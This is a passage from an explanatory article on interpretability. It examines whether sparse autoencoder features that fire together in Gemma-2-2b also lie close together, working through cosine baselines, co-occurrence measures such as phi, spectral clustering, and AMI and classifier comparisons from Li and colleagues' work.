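# Do related features lie close together in a sparse autoencoder? Measurement, random baselines and the comparison with brain regions

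## The directions a sparse autoencoder learns and what closeness between them means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. Each part, or feature, responds to something fairly specific in the text (a famous bridge, a bug in a program, Arabic script) and has a direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so one can ask which features lie near each other. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) reported that the features for mathematics and code lie together in one part of the space, and they likened this group to a functional lobe of the brain. The meaning of this claim depends on what the directions are and on what "near" means in so many dimensions, where intuitions from three dimensions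 are mostly wrong.

### From activations to features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer computes an output from the list and adds it to the list. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2b, the small open model that Li and colleagues studied, the vector has 2,304 entries and the model has 26 layers (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024, *Gemma 2*).

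Reading the entries one at a time reveals little, because nothing in the residual stream makes its coordinate axes special, at least to a first approximation. SAEs are based on the assumption that the network computes many features, each with one direction. Under this assumption, the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by a strength, and almost all of the strengths are zero at any moment.

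The SAE has two halves. The encoder works out the strengths, and the decoder adds the directions back up. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on a commercial model, the strength of feature i for an activation vector x is

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where wᵢ is a list of encoder weights, cᵢ is an offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The reconstruction is

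x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector and dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small. The loss is the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths, which pushes most strengths to zero. (Li and colleagues write the penalty as a count of the features that fire, which serves the same purpose.)

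A small example with two dimensions and three features shows the arithmetic. The decoder vectors are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.8, 0.6), all of length one. The encoder weights are w₁ = (1, −0.75), w₂ = (0, 1.25) and w₃ = (−0.8, 0.6), with a single offset of −0.1 on feature 1. For the activation vector (2.6, 0.8), feature 1 gets 2.6 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.9, feature 2 gets 1.0, and feature 3 gets −1.6, which the ReLU turns into zero. The decoder adds 1.9 × (1, 0) to 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) and returns (2.5, 0.8), which is off by 0.1 in the first entry, a squared error of 0.01. With λ at 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 2.9 = 0.58 and the loss is 0.59. A perfect reconstruction, with strengths of 2.0 and 1.0, would have a higher loss of 0.60. Real SAEs also reconstruct their inputs imperfectly. Those of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer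 than 300 features firing on an average token. Any information in the unexplained remainder has no feature to represent it, so it has no position that could be compared with others.

### Why the decoder vector serves as the position

Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, and how close two features are can depend on which is used. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. In the miniature, the decoder vectors of features 1 and 2 have a cosine of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, while their encoder vectors have a cosine of −0.6.

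The disagreement arises because feature 2 contributes to the first entry of the vector. The encoder has to subtract that contribution to measure how strong feature 1 is, which makes w₁ exactly perpendicular to d₂. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask give this as the reason for identifying features by their decoder vectors, and they credit the argument to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Encoder weights both detect a feature and keep other features from interfering. The decoder vector is what the feature adds to the reconstruction, so it determines what later layers would receive.

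Bussmann and Leask also found that, for similar features, the cosine between two features' decoder directions correlates highly with a measure of how much the tokens they fire on overlap. This is an early hint that closeness is related to firing together, but it covers only pairs that were already similar.

The comparison has to ignore the lengths of the decoder vectors, so each is scaled to length one. The scaled vectors are points on a sphere, and together they make up the feature cloud. Length also matters during training. If the penalty depended only on the strengths, an SAE could lower its loss without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

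A feature's index number carries no spatial information. The reconstruction is a sum, so shuffling the features, with their encoder weights and decoder vectors moved together, leaves the SAE's outputs unchanged. Feature 4,001 is therefore no more likely to be close to feature 4,002 than to feature 12. A neuron has a location in the brain regardless of what it responds to, whereas a feature has only its direction. Some decoder vectors also belong to features that have no function. In the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, though each has a decoder vector.

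### How close is close?

Unlike in a plane, two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. We can choose coordinates so that one of the two unit vectors is (1, 0, 0, …). Its cosine with a random unit vector u is then the first entry of u. The squares of the d entries of u add up to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each has a mean square of 1/d. The mean is zero by symmetry, so the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For Gemma-2-2b, with d = 2,304, that is 1/48, or about 0.021.

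A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, which is close to a right angle. In this space, however, it is almost five standard deviations above the mean cosine between two random directions.

The random baseline is higher for nearest neighbours than for single pairs, because each feature has many chances of a lucky match. The main SAE studied by Li and colleagues has 16,384 features. The largest of 16,383 draws from a bell curve is typically about four standard deviations above the mean, so in a random cloud of this size, a typical feature and its nearest neighbour would have a cosine of only about 0.08. Even the closest of the roughly 134 million pairs would have a cosine of no more than about 0.12.

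Real SAEs easily exceed such values. Bussmann and Leask compared two SAEs for GPT-2 small, an older model with a residual stream of 768 dimensions. One SAE had 768 features and the other had 1,536. A feature for the word "with" in the larger SAE had a partner in the smaller one at a cosine of 0.99. For the larger SAE's "make sure" feature, the closest matches were a feature for "suggest", "note" and "report" at 0.35 and one for "surely" and "no doubt" at 0.30. Bussmann and Leask count a feature as new unless it has a match above 0.7, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary, so "make sure" counted as new. Yet the nearest of 768 random directions in that space would have a cosine of only about 0.11. A cosine of 0.35 is much too low for two features to be versions of the same thing, but it is also much higher than chance would produce if directions were spread evenly over the sphere. Real features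 are not spread evenly, and how much of the excess this explains is a separate question about the choice of baseline.

### Rotation, stretching and the choice of inner product

Rotating the whole space leaves every cosine unchanged, but stretching it along one direction can change them. Doubling the first coordinate in the miniature example turns d₁ and d₂ into (2, 0) and (1.2, 0.8), which raises their cosine from 0.6 to 0.83. It also changes the cosine between d₂ and d₃, which were perpendicular, from 0 to −0.58. Halving the first coordinate instead lowers the cosine between d₁ and d₂ to 0.35. A list of nearest neighbours therefore depends on the choice of inner product, which sets how much each direction in the space counts.

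The model itself only partly determines which directions are close together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can apply any invertible linear transformation, such as a stretch, to a model's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) and cancel it in the weights that read them. Two models could therefore produce the same text in every case but differ in which words are neighbours.

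Two facts favor the ordinary inner product in practice, though they don't make ordinary cosine similarity the only correct measure. First, the SAE's loss uses plain squared distance, so an error of a given size adds the same amount to the loss whatever its direction, and stretching the activations before training would generally lead to different features. Second, Gemma 2 rescales vectors by their root-mean-square size at the input and output of each sublayer, and that size doesn't change under rotation but does under stretching.

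Li and colleagues met this problem in another part of their paper, where they looked for parallelograms among activation vectors. If the step from Austria to Vienna matches the step from Switzerland to Bern, the four points should form a parallelogram, or at least a trapezoid. At first they found mostly noise. In the model's earliest layer, the steps varied most along a direction that tracked word length, and "Switzerland" is longer than "Austria". When they projected out such directions using linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, the same vectors formed much clearer shapes because those differences no longer counted.

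### What the toy models led people to expect

A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for at most 2,304 perpendicular directions. A network that uses more features than that has to let some of them overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied it in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated lists of artificial features, each usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and trained a network to compress each list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. One set-up had 20 features and 5 dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the five most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

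Packing causes interference because when two directions overlap, one feature firing looks a little like the other firing. Interference grows with the overlap, so training pushes directions apart. Interference does little harm when features are rare, because two rare features seldom fire at once.

If this carries over to a large model, its features should be as close to perpendicular as their number allows. That prediction is hard to distinguish from chance. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the typical (root-mean-square) cosine cannot fall below 0.019, according to a standard inequality called the Welch bound, and it is only 0.021 for random directions. In either case, no feature would have a close neighbour. But the basic toy experiments used independent features, so the data contained no relationships for the geometry to reflect.

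### The neighbourhoods

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of several sizes on the outputs of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, rather than on a residual stream. They plotted the decoder vectors from the SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features together using UMAP, an algorithm that places high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours mostly stay near neighbours. The vectors formed tight clusters on the map, including one of features for Arabic script and another of features for base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

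Some of this was feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several similar, narrower features in a larger one. The smallest SAE had one base64 feature, the middle one had three, and the largest had many more. Bricken and colleagues concluded that similar features have small angles between them, and acknowledged that the toy theory was incomplete. The toy experiments had included some correlated features, but these were correlated only in whether they fired and had nothing like a shared effect on the model's output.

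The map pools three SAEs trained on the same activations, so a feature that all three learned appears three times in nearly the same place and forms a small clump even when no related features are nearby.

Templeton and colleagues then applied SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features to the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of their paper, they start from a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and move outwards by cosine similarity. They find features for Alcatraz and the Presidio nearby, Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County further out, and tourist attractions in other parts of the world, such as the Isle of Skye, further still. Anthropic's summary for general readers adds the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*. A single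 San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE splits into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also have a group of earthquake features that did not come from a split, since the smallest SAE has no related feature in the same area.

More abstract subjects gave less tidy results. Around an immunology feature there were separate clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, and a cluster for legal and social immunity far from the others. The area around "inner conflict" did not divide cleanly. Features for balancing trade-offs lay next to features for opposing principles, and those for guilt and emotional struggle were farther away. The paper's summary is that distance between decoder vectors "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space".

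This is suggestive but thin evidence for a general rule. The researchers chose the starting points. Relatedness was judged by reading the labels, and people easily see connections that aren't there. UMAP can also show clusters in data that has none. No neighbourhood came with a baseline for how random directions, or randomly chosen features, would have looked to the same readers. Neighbourhoods are also small, so features about San Francisco could sit side by side in patches all over the cloud without the cloud as a whole having separate regions for geography and code.

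Li and colleagues looked for the larger pattern using measurements instead of maps, though they call their analogies "playful" and not meant to be precise. Their result raises three questions. Do related features lie close together at the scale of whole subjects? Are they closer than they would be by chance, given the shape of the cloud the features form? And if so, does the arrangement resemble a brain's in any way other than placing similar things near each other?

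## Grouping features by when they fire

A fair test of whether related features lie close together must identify related features without using their positions. Li and colleagues count two features as related if they tend to fire in the same stretches of text. Using only this information, they divide the features of one SAE into groups, which they call "lobes". That name presupposes a resemblance to the brain, so "functional group" is a more neutral term.

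### Counting joint firings

Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents from The Pile through Gemma-2-2b and recorded which features fired at layer 12 of the residual stream, near the middle of the model. The Pile is a large public text collection that labels each document with its subset. Their SAE comes from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. On an average token, 41 of its 16,384 features fire. They give no specific reason for choosing layer 12, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as the stage where the model starts to develop a concept-level understanding of its input. In the earliest layers, many features correspond to single words, so groups of them would probably reflect vocabulary more than subject matter.

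A feature counts as firing on a token if its strength is above 1, which excludes the faintest responses. The researchers split the text into blocks of 256 tokens and record only whether each feature fired at least once in each block. Two features co-occur if both fired in the same block, even 200 tokens apart.

The unit is this coarse because features for the same subject often fire on different tokens. On a page of Python, one code feature might fire on function names, another on closing brackets and a third on comments. Li and colleagues wanted to catch features that fire in the same document, and they describe the block as a coarse "time resolution".

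They use at most 1,024 tokens, or four blocks, from each document, and no more than 200,000 blocks in all. The per-document limit keeps a few very long documents from dominating the counts.

Two features firing in the same block once is weak evidence that they are related. If the 41 firings per token were independent and spread evenly over the features, about 47% of all features would fire at least once in an average block. The true share is lower because real features fire in bursts, some fire far more often than others, and the cut-off removes some firings. But many unrelated features still fire in the same block, so related pairs can be identified only by how often they fire together over many thousands of blocks.

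### Five measures of affinity

The counting gives the number of blocks in which each feature fired and the number in which each pair fired together. The shared count is a poor measure of relatedness by itself, because two features that fire often share many blocks by chance. Li and colleagues therefore tried five formulas that turn the counts into an affinity score for each pair.

Suppose there are 1,000 blocks. Feature A fires in 100 of them, feature B in 80, and both fire in 40. Then A fires without B in 60 blocks, B fires without A in 40, and neither fires in 860. If A and B fired independently, both would fire in about 100 × 80 / 1,000 = 8 blocks. The table gives the five scores for the 40 joint firings and for the 8 expected by chance.

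| Measure | Formula | 40 joint firings | 8 joint firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | (both + neither) / all blocks | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Jaccard | both / (both + A only + B only) | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Dice | 2 × both / (blocks with A + blocks with B) | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Overlap | both / blocks with the rarer feature | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Phi | (both × neither − A only × B only) / √(A × not A × B × not B) | 0.39 | 0.00 |

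The numerator of phi is 40 × 860 − 60 × 40 = 32,000. The denominator is the square root of 100 × 900 × 80 × 920, or about 81,400, so phi is about 0.39.

Simple matching counts blocks where neither feature fires as agreement. Since most features don't fire in most blocks, nearly every pair scores highly. Two features that fire in 10 blocks each, but never in the same one, score 0.98. That is higher than the score for A and B, which fire together five times as often as chance predicts.

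Jaccard and Dice leave out the blocks where neither feature fires. They always rank pairs in the same order, because Dice equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score. But the gaps between scores differ, so the two can still lead to different groups. Both scores are low whenever one feature fires much more often than the other. If a narrow feature fires in 10 blocks, and a broad one fires in those 10 and 490 others, their Jaccard score is 0.02.

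The overlap coefficient gives that pair a 1, which seems more appropriate because the narrow feature never fires without the broad one. But it also gives high scores to pairs in which one feature fires almost everywhere. A feature active in 900 of the 1,000 blocks will be active in about 90% of the blocks where an unrelated narrow feature fires, so the pair's overlap is about 0.9, even though its phi is about zero.

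Phi is the correlation coefficient applied to two yes/no variables. It is the only one of the five measures that is zero whenever two features fire together as often as chance predicts, however common they are. Its range still depends on how often the features fire. Phi for A and B could be at most 0.88, because B fires in fewer blocks than A, and it would be only −0.10 if they never fired together. For two features that fire in 10 blocks each and never together, phi is −0.01. For rare features, phi therefore shows firing together more often than chance much more clearly than firing together less often.

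Phi is also unstable for rare features. If two features each fire in 20 of 200,000 blocks, they should share almost none by chance. One shared block gives a phi of 0.05, and four, which could all come from a single odd document, give 0.20. For a feature that never fires in the sample, phi is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Li and colleagues do not say what they did with such features.

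Of the five measures, they prefer phi because its groups agree best with the positions of the features. The positions therefore influenced the choice of measure, although no grouping is computed from them.

### From affinities to groups

The next step is to divide the 16,384 features into a few groups using only the affinity of each pair. Spectral clustering is a standard method for this. It treats the features as points in a network, with each affinity as the weight of the line between two points, and looks for a division that leaves only low-weight lines between groups.

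An example with four features, P, Q, R and S, shows the steps. Suppose the affinity is 0.4 between P and Q, 0.4 between R and S, 0.1 between Q and R, and zero for every other pair. The natural division is to group P with Q and R with S.

The first step adds up the affinities of each feature. These totals, called degrees, are 0.4 for P, 0.5 for Q, 0.5 for R and 0.4 for S. The second step builds a matrix called the graph Laplacian,

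L = D − W

where W is the table of affinities and D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The usefulness of L comes from an identity that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, proves in a few lines. If we give each feature i a number uᵢ, then

uᵀLu = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The total is small when strongly linked features have similar numbers. The third step finds the sets of numbers that do this best. They are the solutions of Lu = λDu with the smallest values of λ.

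One solution always has λ = 0 and gives every feature the same number, so it doesn't separate the features into groups. In the example, the next solution has λ = 0.2 and gives P, Q, R and S the numbers 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. (For P, the left side of the equation is 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the right side is 0.2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.08.) The signs already separate P and Q from R and S.

To find k groups, the method keeps the first k solutions, which give each feature k coordinates. These coordinates describe the feature's pattern of co-occurrence and do not depend on its decoder vector. The last step runs k-means on them. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Li and colleagues used *sklearn.cluster.SpectralClustering* from scikit-learn, a free Python library. By default, it runs k-means from ten starting positions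 and keeps the result with the tightest groups.

Von Luxburg shows that if no lines run between the groups, there is one solution with λ = 0 for each group, and the coordinates identify the groups exactly. Weak lines between the groups, as in the example, blur the coordinates slightly. If the data contains no groups, the method still returns as many as the user asked for.

The method also tends to avoid very small groups. For two groups, it approximates the division with the lowest normalised cut, which is the weight of the severed lines divided by the total degree of one side, plus the same weight divided by the total degree of the other. Separating P and Q from R and S gives a normalised cut of 0.1/0.9 + 0.1/0.9 = 0.22, while splitting off P alone gives 0.4/0.4 + 0.4/1.4 = 1.29. So if the method divides a set of features into two groups of similar size, that similarity is partly a result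 of the method.

### The problem of negative affinities

All of this assumes that no affinity is negative. Four of the five measures can't be negative, but phi is negative for any pair of features that fires together less often than chance predicts. Li and colleagues do not say in the paper how they treated negative values.

scikit-learn would not have stopped them from using such values. According to its documentation, users should supply only non-negative similarities, but the algorithm does not check for this. The library's source code (*Algorithms for spectral clustering*, by Varoquaux, Cheung and colleagues) passes a precomputed affinity matrix to the next step unchanged.

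If a weight is negative, giving the two features different numbers makes the sum above smaller, so the method usually separates features that tend not to fire together, as it should. But λ = 0 may no longer be the smallest value. The normalisation also takes the square root of each degree, which is not a real number if the degree is negative. The documentation of SciPy, another Python library, warns that its routine for the normalised Laplacian may fail for this reason. A degree can be negative even when the individual values are tiny. For example, ten close partners at 0.39 add 3.9 to a feature's degree, while 16,000 other features at −0.001 subtract 16.

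Two repairs are common. One replaces every negative value with zero, which discards the information about which pairs fire together less often than chance but leaves the other values unchanged. The other adds 1 to every phi and halves the result. That puts unrelated pairs at 0.5 and a pair like A and B at 0.70, so thousands of unrelated features outweigh each feature's few strong partners.

It is also unclear what Li and colleagues mean by "default settings" for their clustering. By default, scikit-learn's main spectral clustering tool treats each row of its input as a list of coordinates and computes new affinities, all positive, from the distances between rows. Given an affinity matrix, it would group features that tend to fire with the same other features, which is not quite the same as grouping features that fire together. The function `spectral_clustering` uses the matrix directly, and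 this is the more likely reading because the paper describes clustering the affinity matrix itself. Anyone repeating the test should take both settings from the published code, since the paper's description fits more than one procedure.

### Naming the groups

The clustering gives only a group number for each feature. To find out what the groups respond to, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents from The Pile through the model, again in blocks of 256 tokens. For each block, they calculated the share of each group's features that fired and recorded which group had the highest share. They then counted how often each group ranked highest in each type of document.

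With two groups, the features divided into roughly equal parts, one active on code and mathematics documents and the other on English documents. With three, the code and mathematics group changed little and the English group split. One of the new groups was the most active of the three mainly on short text and dialogue, such as chat comments and parliamentary proceedings, and the other mainly on scientific papers.

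The division seems to sort text by form at least as much as by subject. Chat rooms and parliaments have little subject matter in common, but both consist of people addressing each other in turn. Scientific papers often contain mathematics, yet they are grouped separately from the mathematics documents. Neither partition separates mathematics from code. The groups mainly seem to reflect how technical notation, conversation and formal prose differ on the page.

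Li and colleagues also coloured the same t-SNE map of the features by the groups from each of the five measures (t-SNE is a method similar to UMAP). They see the code and mathematics group in every version, which is reassuring because the measures have quite different faults. But all five start from the same counts, and the published tally of winners covers only the three groups found with phi. For the other measures, the evidence is that the coloured areas look alike.

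The tally discards the margin by which a group wins each block. Suppose that in every block of some document type, 5.2% of group 2's features fire and 5.0% of group 0's. Group 2 then wins every block, and the chart shows it with 100% of that document type. If the groups are equally large, group 2 supplies only 51% of the features that fired. The chart would look the same if the shares were 9% and 1%. A reader could easily conclude that only one group fires on that document type, when both may fire in every block.

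A group can also score higher or lower than another for reasons unrelated to subject. If 8% of one group's features fire in a typical block and only 4% of another's do, the second group has to double its activity on its own subject just to match the first. Features that never fire make this worse, because they enlarge a group without ever adding to its score. Reporting the average share of each group that fires for each document type, next to that group's average over all documents, would be more informative.

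Some of the match between groups and document types was also to be expected. The method grouped features that fire in the same documents, and the naming step then showed that features in different groups tend to fire in different types of document from the same collection. The match provides useful labels for the groups, but it is not independent evidence that the model is organised into these parts.

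### How the settings affect the groups

Block length changes which features carry information. A feature that fires independently on one token in a thousand appears in 23% of blocks of 256 tokens and in 64% of blocks of 1,024. A feature that fires on one token in a hundred appears in 92% of the shorter blocks and nearly all of the longer ones. Phi compares blocks where a feature is present with blocks where it is absent, so it gives little information about a feature that is almost always present and none about one that is always present. Longer blocks therefore favour rare features and broad themes, while very short blocks favour features that fire on the same word or phrase and might produce quite different groups.

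The cut-off of 1 affects features unevenly. It removes only the weakest firings of a feature that often reaches a strength of 50, but it removes most firings of one that rarely exceeds 1.5, which can make a common feature look rare. Setting a separate cut-off for each feature, for example at a fixed fraction of its maximum, would treat them more alike. Whatever the cut-off, the yes/no record gives a feature that fires once at 1.1 the same weight as one that fires strongly on every line.

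The corpus matters more than either of these. Two features might fire only in code, each in half of all code blocks and independently of each other. In a corpus of 1,000 blocks with 200 blocks of code, each fires in 100 blocks and they share 50, which gives a phi of 0.44. With the same model and SAE, phi falls to 0.33 if 500 of the 1,000 blocks are code, and to zero if all of them are. The features have a high phi in the mixed corpus because both are absent from everything that isn't code, and the same holds for any pair of features limited to one kind of document. The Pile mixes very different kinds of text, so it is well suited to producing these broad groups. A corpus of recipes, novels and legal contracts would not produce a code group, because it contains no code.

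The mix of features also reflects the model's training data. Google PAIR, a research group, mapped 16,384 Gemma Scope features and found that many were devoted to programming, which it thinks is likely due to the training data. A large group of code features may therefore reflect how much code the model was trained on more than any special role for code in how the model works.

The most visible choice is the number of groups, and a common way to make it is to look for a jump in the values of λ. In the four-feature example these are 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2.0, and the jump after the second value suggests two groups. Li and colleagues do not report the values for their affinity matrix, so it is unclear whether two or three groups is the natural choice. They tried a range of numbers instead, and acknowledge that the right scale is an open question. Neuroscientists can study single neurons, groups of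 neurons or groups of groups, and it isn't obvious in advance which will be most useful.

The partition also assigns every feature to a group. A feature for commas fires in nearly every kind of document, but it is still placed in one group and counts there as fully as a feature for Python loops. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who also cluster features by co-occurrence, report that only some features co-occur strongly. A partition of the whole SAE doesn't show which features fit their group well and which were put there only because no other group fit better. Both kinds count equally when testing whether a group occupies its own region of the space.

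## Measuring whether features that fire together also point in similar directions

The arithmetic of an SAE doesn't require features that fire together to point in similar directions. Two features can fire on the same tokens and have perpendicular decoder vectors, or have nearly the same decoder vector and never fire together. A proposition in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) states that similarity of decoder vectors and similarity of firing do not constrain each other, even in an SAE that reconstructs its inputs perfectly. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that a high cosine means two features write in similar directions, but not necessarily that they are active on the same tokens. So if the functional groups do match regions of the feature cloud, something about the model, the text or the training produced the match.

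Li and colleagues tested in four ways whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. They used a map, a comparison with groups based on position, a classifier, and a check of each feature against its neighbours. The evidence gets more direct in roughly that order, though the four methods measure slightly different things.

### The map

Li and colleagues coloured a t-SNE map of the features by functional group. The colours cover visibly different areas, and the code and mathematics features are mostly together.

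t-SNE starts by giving each point a set of weighted neighbours, with weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve. It widens or narrows the curve for each point until all points have about the same effective number of neighbours, often 30. Then it scatters the points on a plane and moves them a little at a time until the neighbour weights on the plane resemble the original ones. The mismatch it tries to reduce is large when two neighbours end up far apart and small when two unrelated points end up side by side.

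A t-SNE map therefore shows fairly reliably which points are neighbours, but much less reliably how large or dense a cluster is, or how far it is from other clusters. In a purely random cloud of 16,384 directions, a feature's nearest neighbour would be at a distance of about 1.36 and a typical other feature at 1.41, only 4% further. t-SNE would still pick 30 or so neighbours for every point and pull them together, so noise can appear as clumps, especially when the number of neighbours is small. In 2,304 dimensions, 2,305 points can all be the same distance from each other, but on a plane only three can, so t-SNE has to separate some neighbours to fit the rest. The resulting gaps can look like borders. UMAP has much the same weaknesses.

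This matters when people treat such maps as evidence. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* cites both the rich structure of UMAP maps and a circle formed by features for the days of the week as signs that feature positions contain information that superposition does not explain. The circle is better evidence because anyone can check it on the vectors themselves, without a projection.

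Li and colleagues' map has one advantage over a plain UMAP. Its positions come from the decoder vectors and its colours from firing, so the projection can't create agreement between them. If the groups had no relation to position, the colours would be mixed everywhere. But the map can make a weak relation look strong, because a group that occupies many small patches in the full space can appear as one continuous area on the plane. The dots are also larger for features that fire more often, so common features dominate the picture and rare ones could be mixed without anyone noticing.

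### Agreement with groups made from position

For a numerical comparison, Li and colleagues clustered the features again with the same spectral method, this time using the cosine similarity of decoder vectors as the affinity. Each feature then has two group assignments, one based on when it fires and one based on the direction of its decoder vector.

Negative affinities are a bigger problem here than with phi, because about half of all cosines in a random cloud are negative. The journal edition defines the affinity as the inner product of two decoder vectors, but a caption in Li and colleagues' first version of the paper, from October 2024, uses the term "angular similarity". That often means 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the vectors, and is never negative. The term may just be a loose name for the cosine, but if it isn't, the two editions describe different inputs, which could lead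 to different groups.

The score for the comparison is adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature's group in one grouping, U, reduces the uncertainty about its group in the other, V:

I = Σ p(u,v) log₂ [ p(u,v) / (p(u) p(v)) ]

where p(u,v) is the share of features in group u of the first grouping and group v of the second. AMI subtracts the value expected by chance and rescales the result:

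AMI = (I − E) / (½[H(U) + H(V)] − E)

where E is the average of I over random groupings with the same group sizes, and H is the entropy of a grouping, the uncertainty about a feature's group before one knows anything else. This is the version that scikit-learn computes by default. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score 0 on average.

AMI values between 0 and 1 are not intuitive. Suppose both groupings divide the features into two equal halves and agree on 80% of them. Then 40% of the features are in the first group both times, 40% are in the second group both times, and 10% are in each of the two mismatched combinations. Each matching combination contributes 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) = 0.271 bits, and each mismatched one contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) = −0.132 bits. The mutual information is the sum over all four combinations, 0.278 bits. An equal split has an entropy of 1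 bit, and E is only about 0.00004 bits for 16,384 features, so the AMI is 0.28. Agreement on 90% of the features would give an AMI of 0.53.

The correction for chance makes almost no difference with two groups but is essential with many. Two random divisions of 16,384 features into 1,000 equal groups have about 60% of the mutual information of two identical divisions, because each group has only about 16 members and nearly every pair of groups, one from each division, shares one feature or none.

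Li and colleagues give their scores only as plots. In the first version of the paper, the axis for the observed AMI is labeled from 0 to 0.06, so the score is roughly 0.06. The caption omits the number of groups, apparently by mistake, but there were probably two, because the matching plot for the classifier starts at 0.5, the score for guessing between two groups. The reported significance of 954 standard deviations fits this reading. Shuffling the labels of two equal groups would give a standard deviation of about 0.00006, and 954 times that is about 0.06.

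If the groups are about equal in size, an AMI of 0.06 corresponds to agreement on about 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship is real but weak, so clustering the features by position does not accurately separate them into code and English.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for different numbers of groups and all five affinity measures, and phi matched the positions best. The AMI axis on their plot is labeled up to 0.2, so even the best combination falls short of the 0.28 in the worked example, or at most barely reaches it. Phi may have done best because the other measures respond more to how often features fire. But phi's results are the best of five attempts, and someone who had chosen Jaccard in advance would have reported a weaker match from the same data.

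### Predicting a feature's group from its direction

A low AMI can mean that the features' positions have little to do with which ones fire together. It can also mean that the positions do reflect firing, but the clustering grouped the features by some other property. A classifier can distinguish these cases because it is trained to find a direction that separates the functional groups.

Li and colleagues used logistic regression. For two groups, it calculates the probability that a feature with decoder vector d belongs to the first group as

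p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·d + b))

where w is a list of 2,304 weights and b is an offset. Training adjusts these numbers to give high probabilities to the correct groups. The boundary, where p is one half, is a flat surface that cuts the space in two. The method can therefore detect a group that lies on one side of such a surface, and it can't detect one that, say, surrounds another.

They trained on 80% of the features, about 13,100, and tested on the remaining 3,300 or so. A separate test set is necessary because 2,304 adjustable weights can fit a lot of noise. If the labels were assigned by coin toss and the directions were random, a linear fit of this size would still classify about 68% of its training features correctly, but only about half of new ones.

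The reported score is balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy on each group. If one of two groups contained 90% of the features, a classifier that always chose that group would be right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

For two groups, the axis of the published plot runs from 0.5 to 0.8, which suggests a score of about 0.8. The random features used for comparison score about 0.5. Phi again does best of the five measures. The chance level falls as the number of groups rises, to 10% for ten groups and 0.1% for a thousand, so a falling curve on that plot does not by itself mean a weaker relationship.

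An accuracy of 80% is equivalent to an AMI of about 0.28 between the predicted and real groups, nearly five times that of the spatial clusters. So the positions contain much more information about the functional groups than the clustering recovered. This is probably because spectral clustering follows the most prominent divisions of the cloud, and the difference between code and English is not the most prominent one. A direction does separate the two, but finding it requires knowing the groups in advance.

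Feature splitting could raise the classifier's accuracy even if there is no large region for code. It produces families of similar features, and a random train-test split puts some members of a family in the training set and others in the test set. The classifier can then get a test feature right because it learned from a near-copy. Assigning whole families to one side of the split would prevent this.

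The other possibility is that position reflects how often a feature fires. In an appendix, Li and colleagues compared the decoder vectors of a layer 12 SAE with the main directions of variation in the model's activations. The third of the features that fired least often lay more along the leading directions than the rest did. That SAE has 176 features firing per token instead of 41, but they report similar results for the other Gemma Scope SAEs. If one functional group contains more rare features than the other, a classifier can use this to do better than chance without learning anything about subject matter. Running the test separately on features of similar frequency would check for this.

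### Each feature and its neighbours

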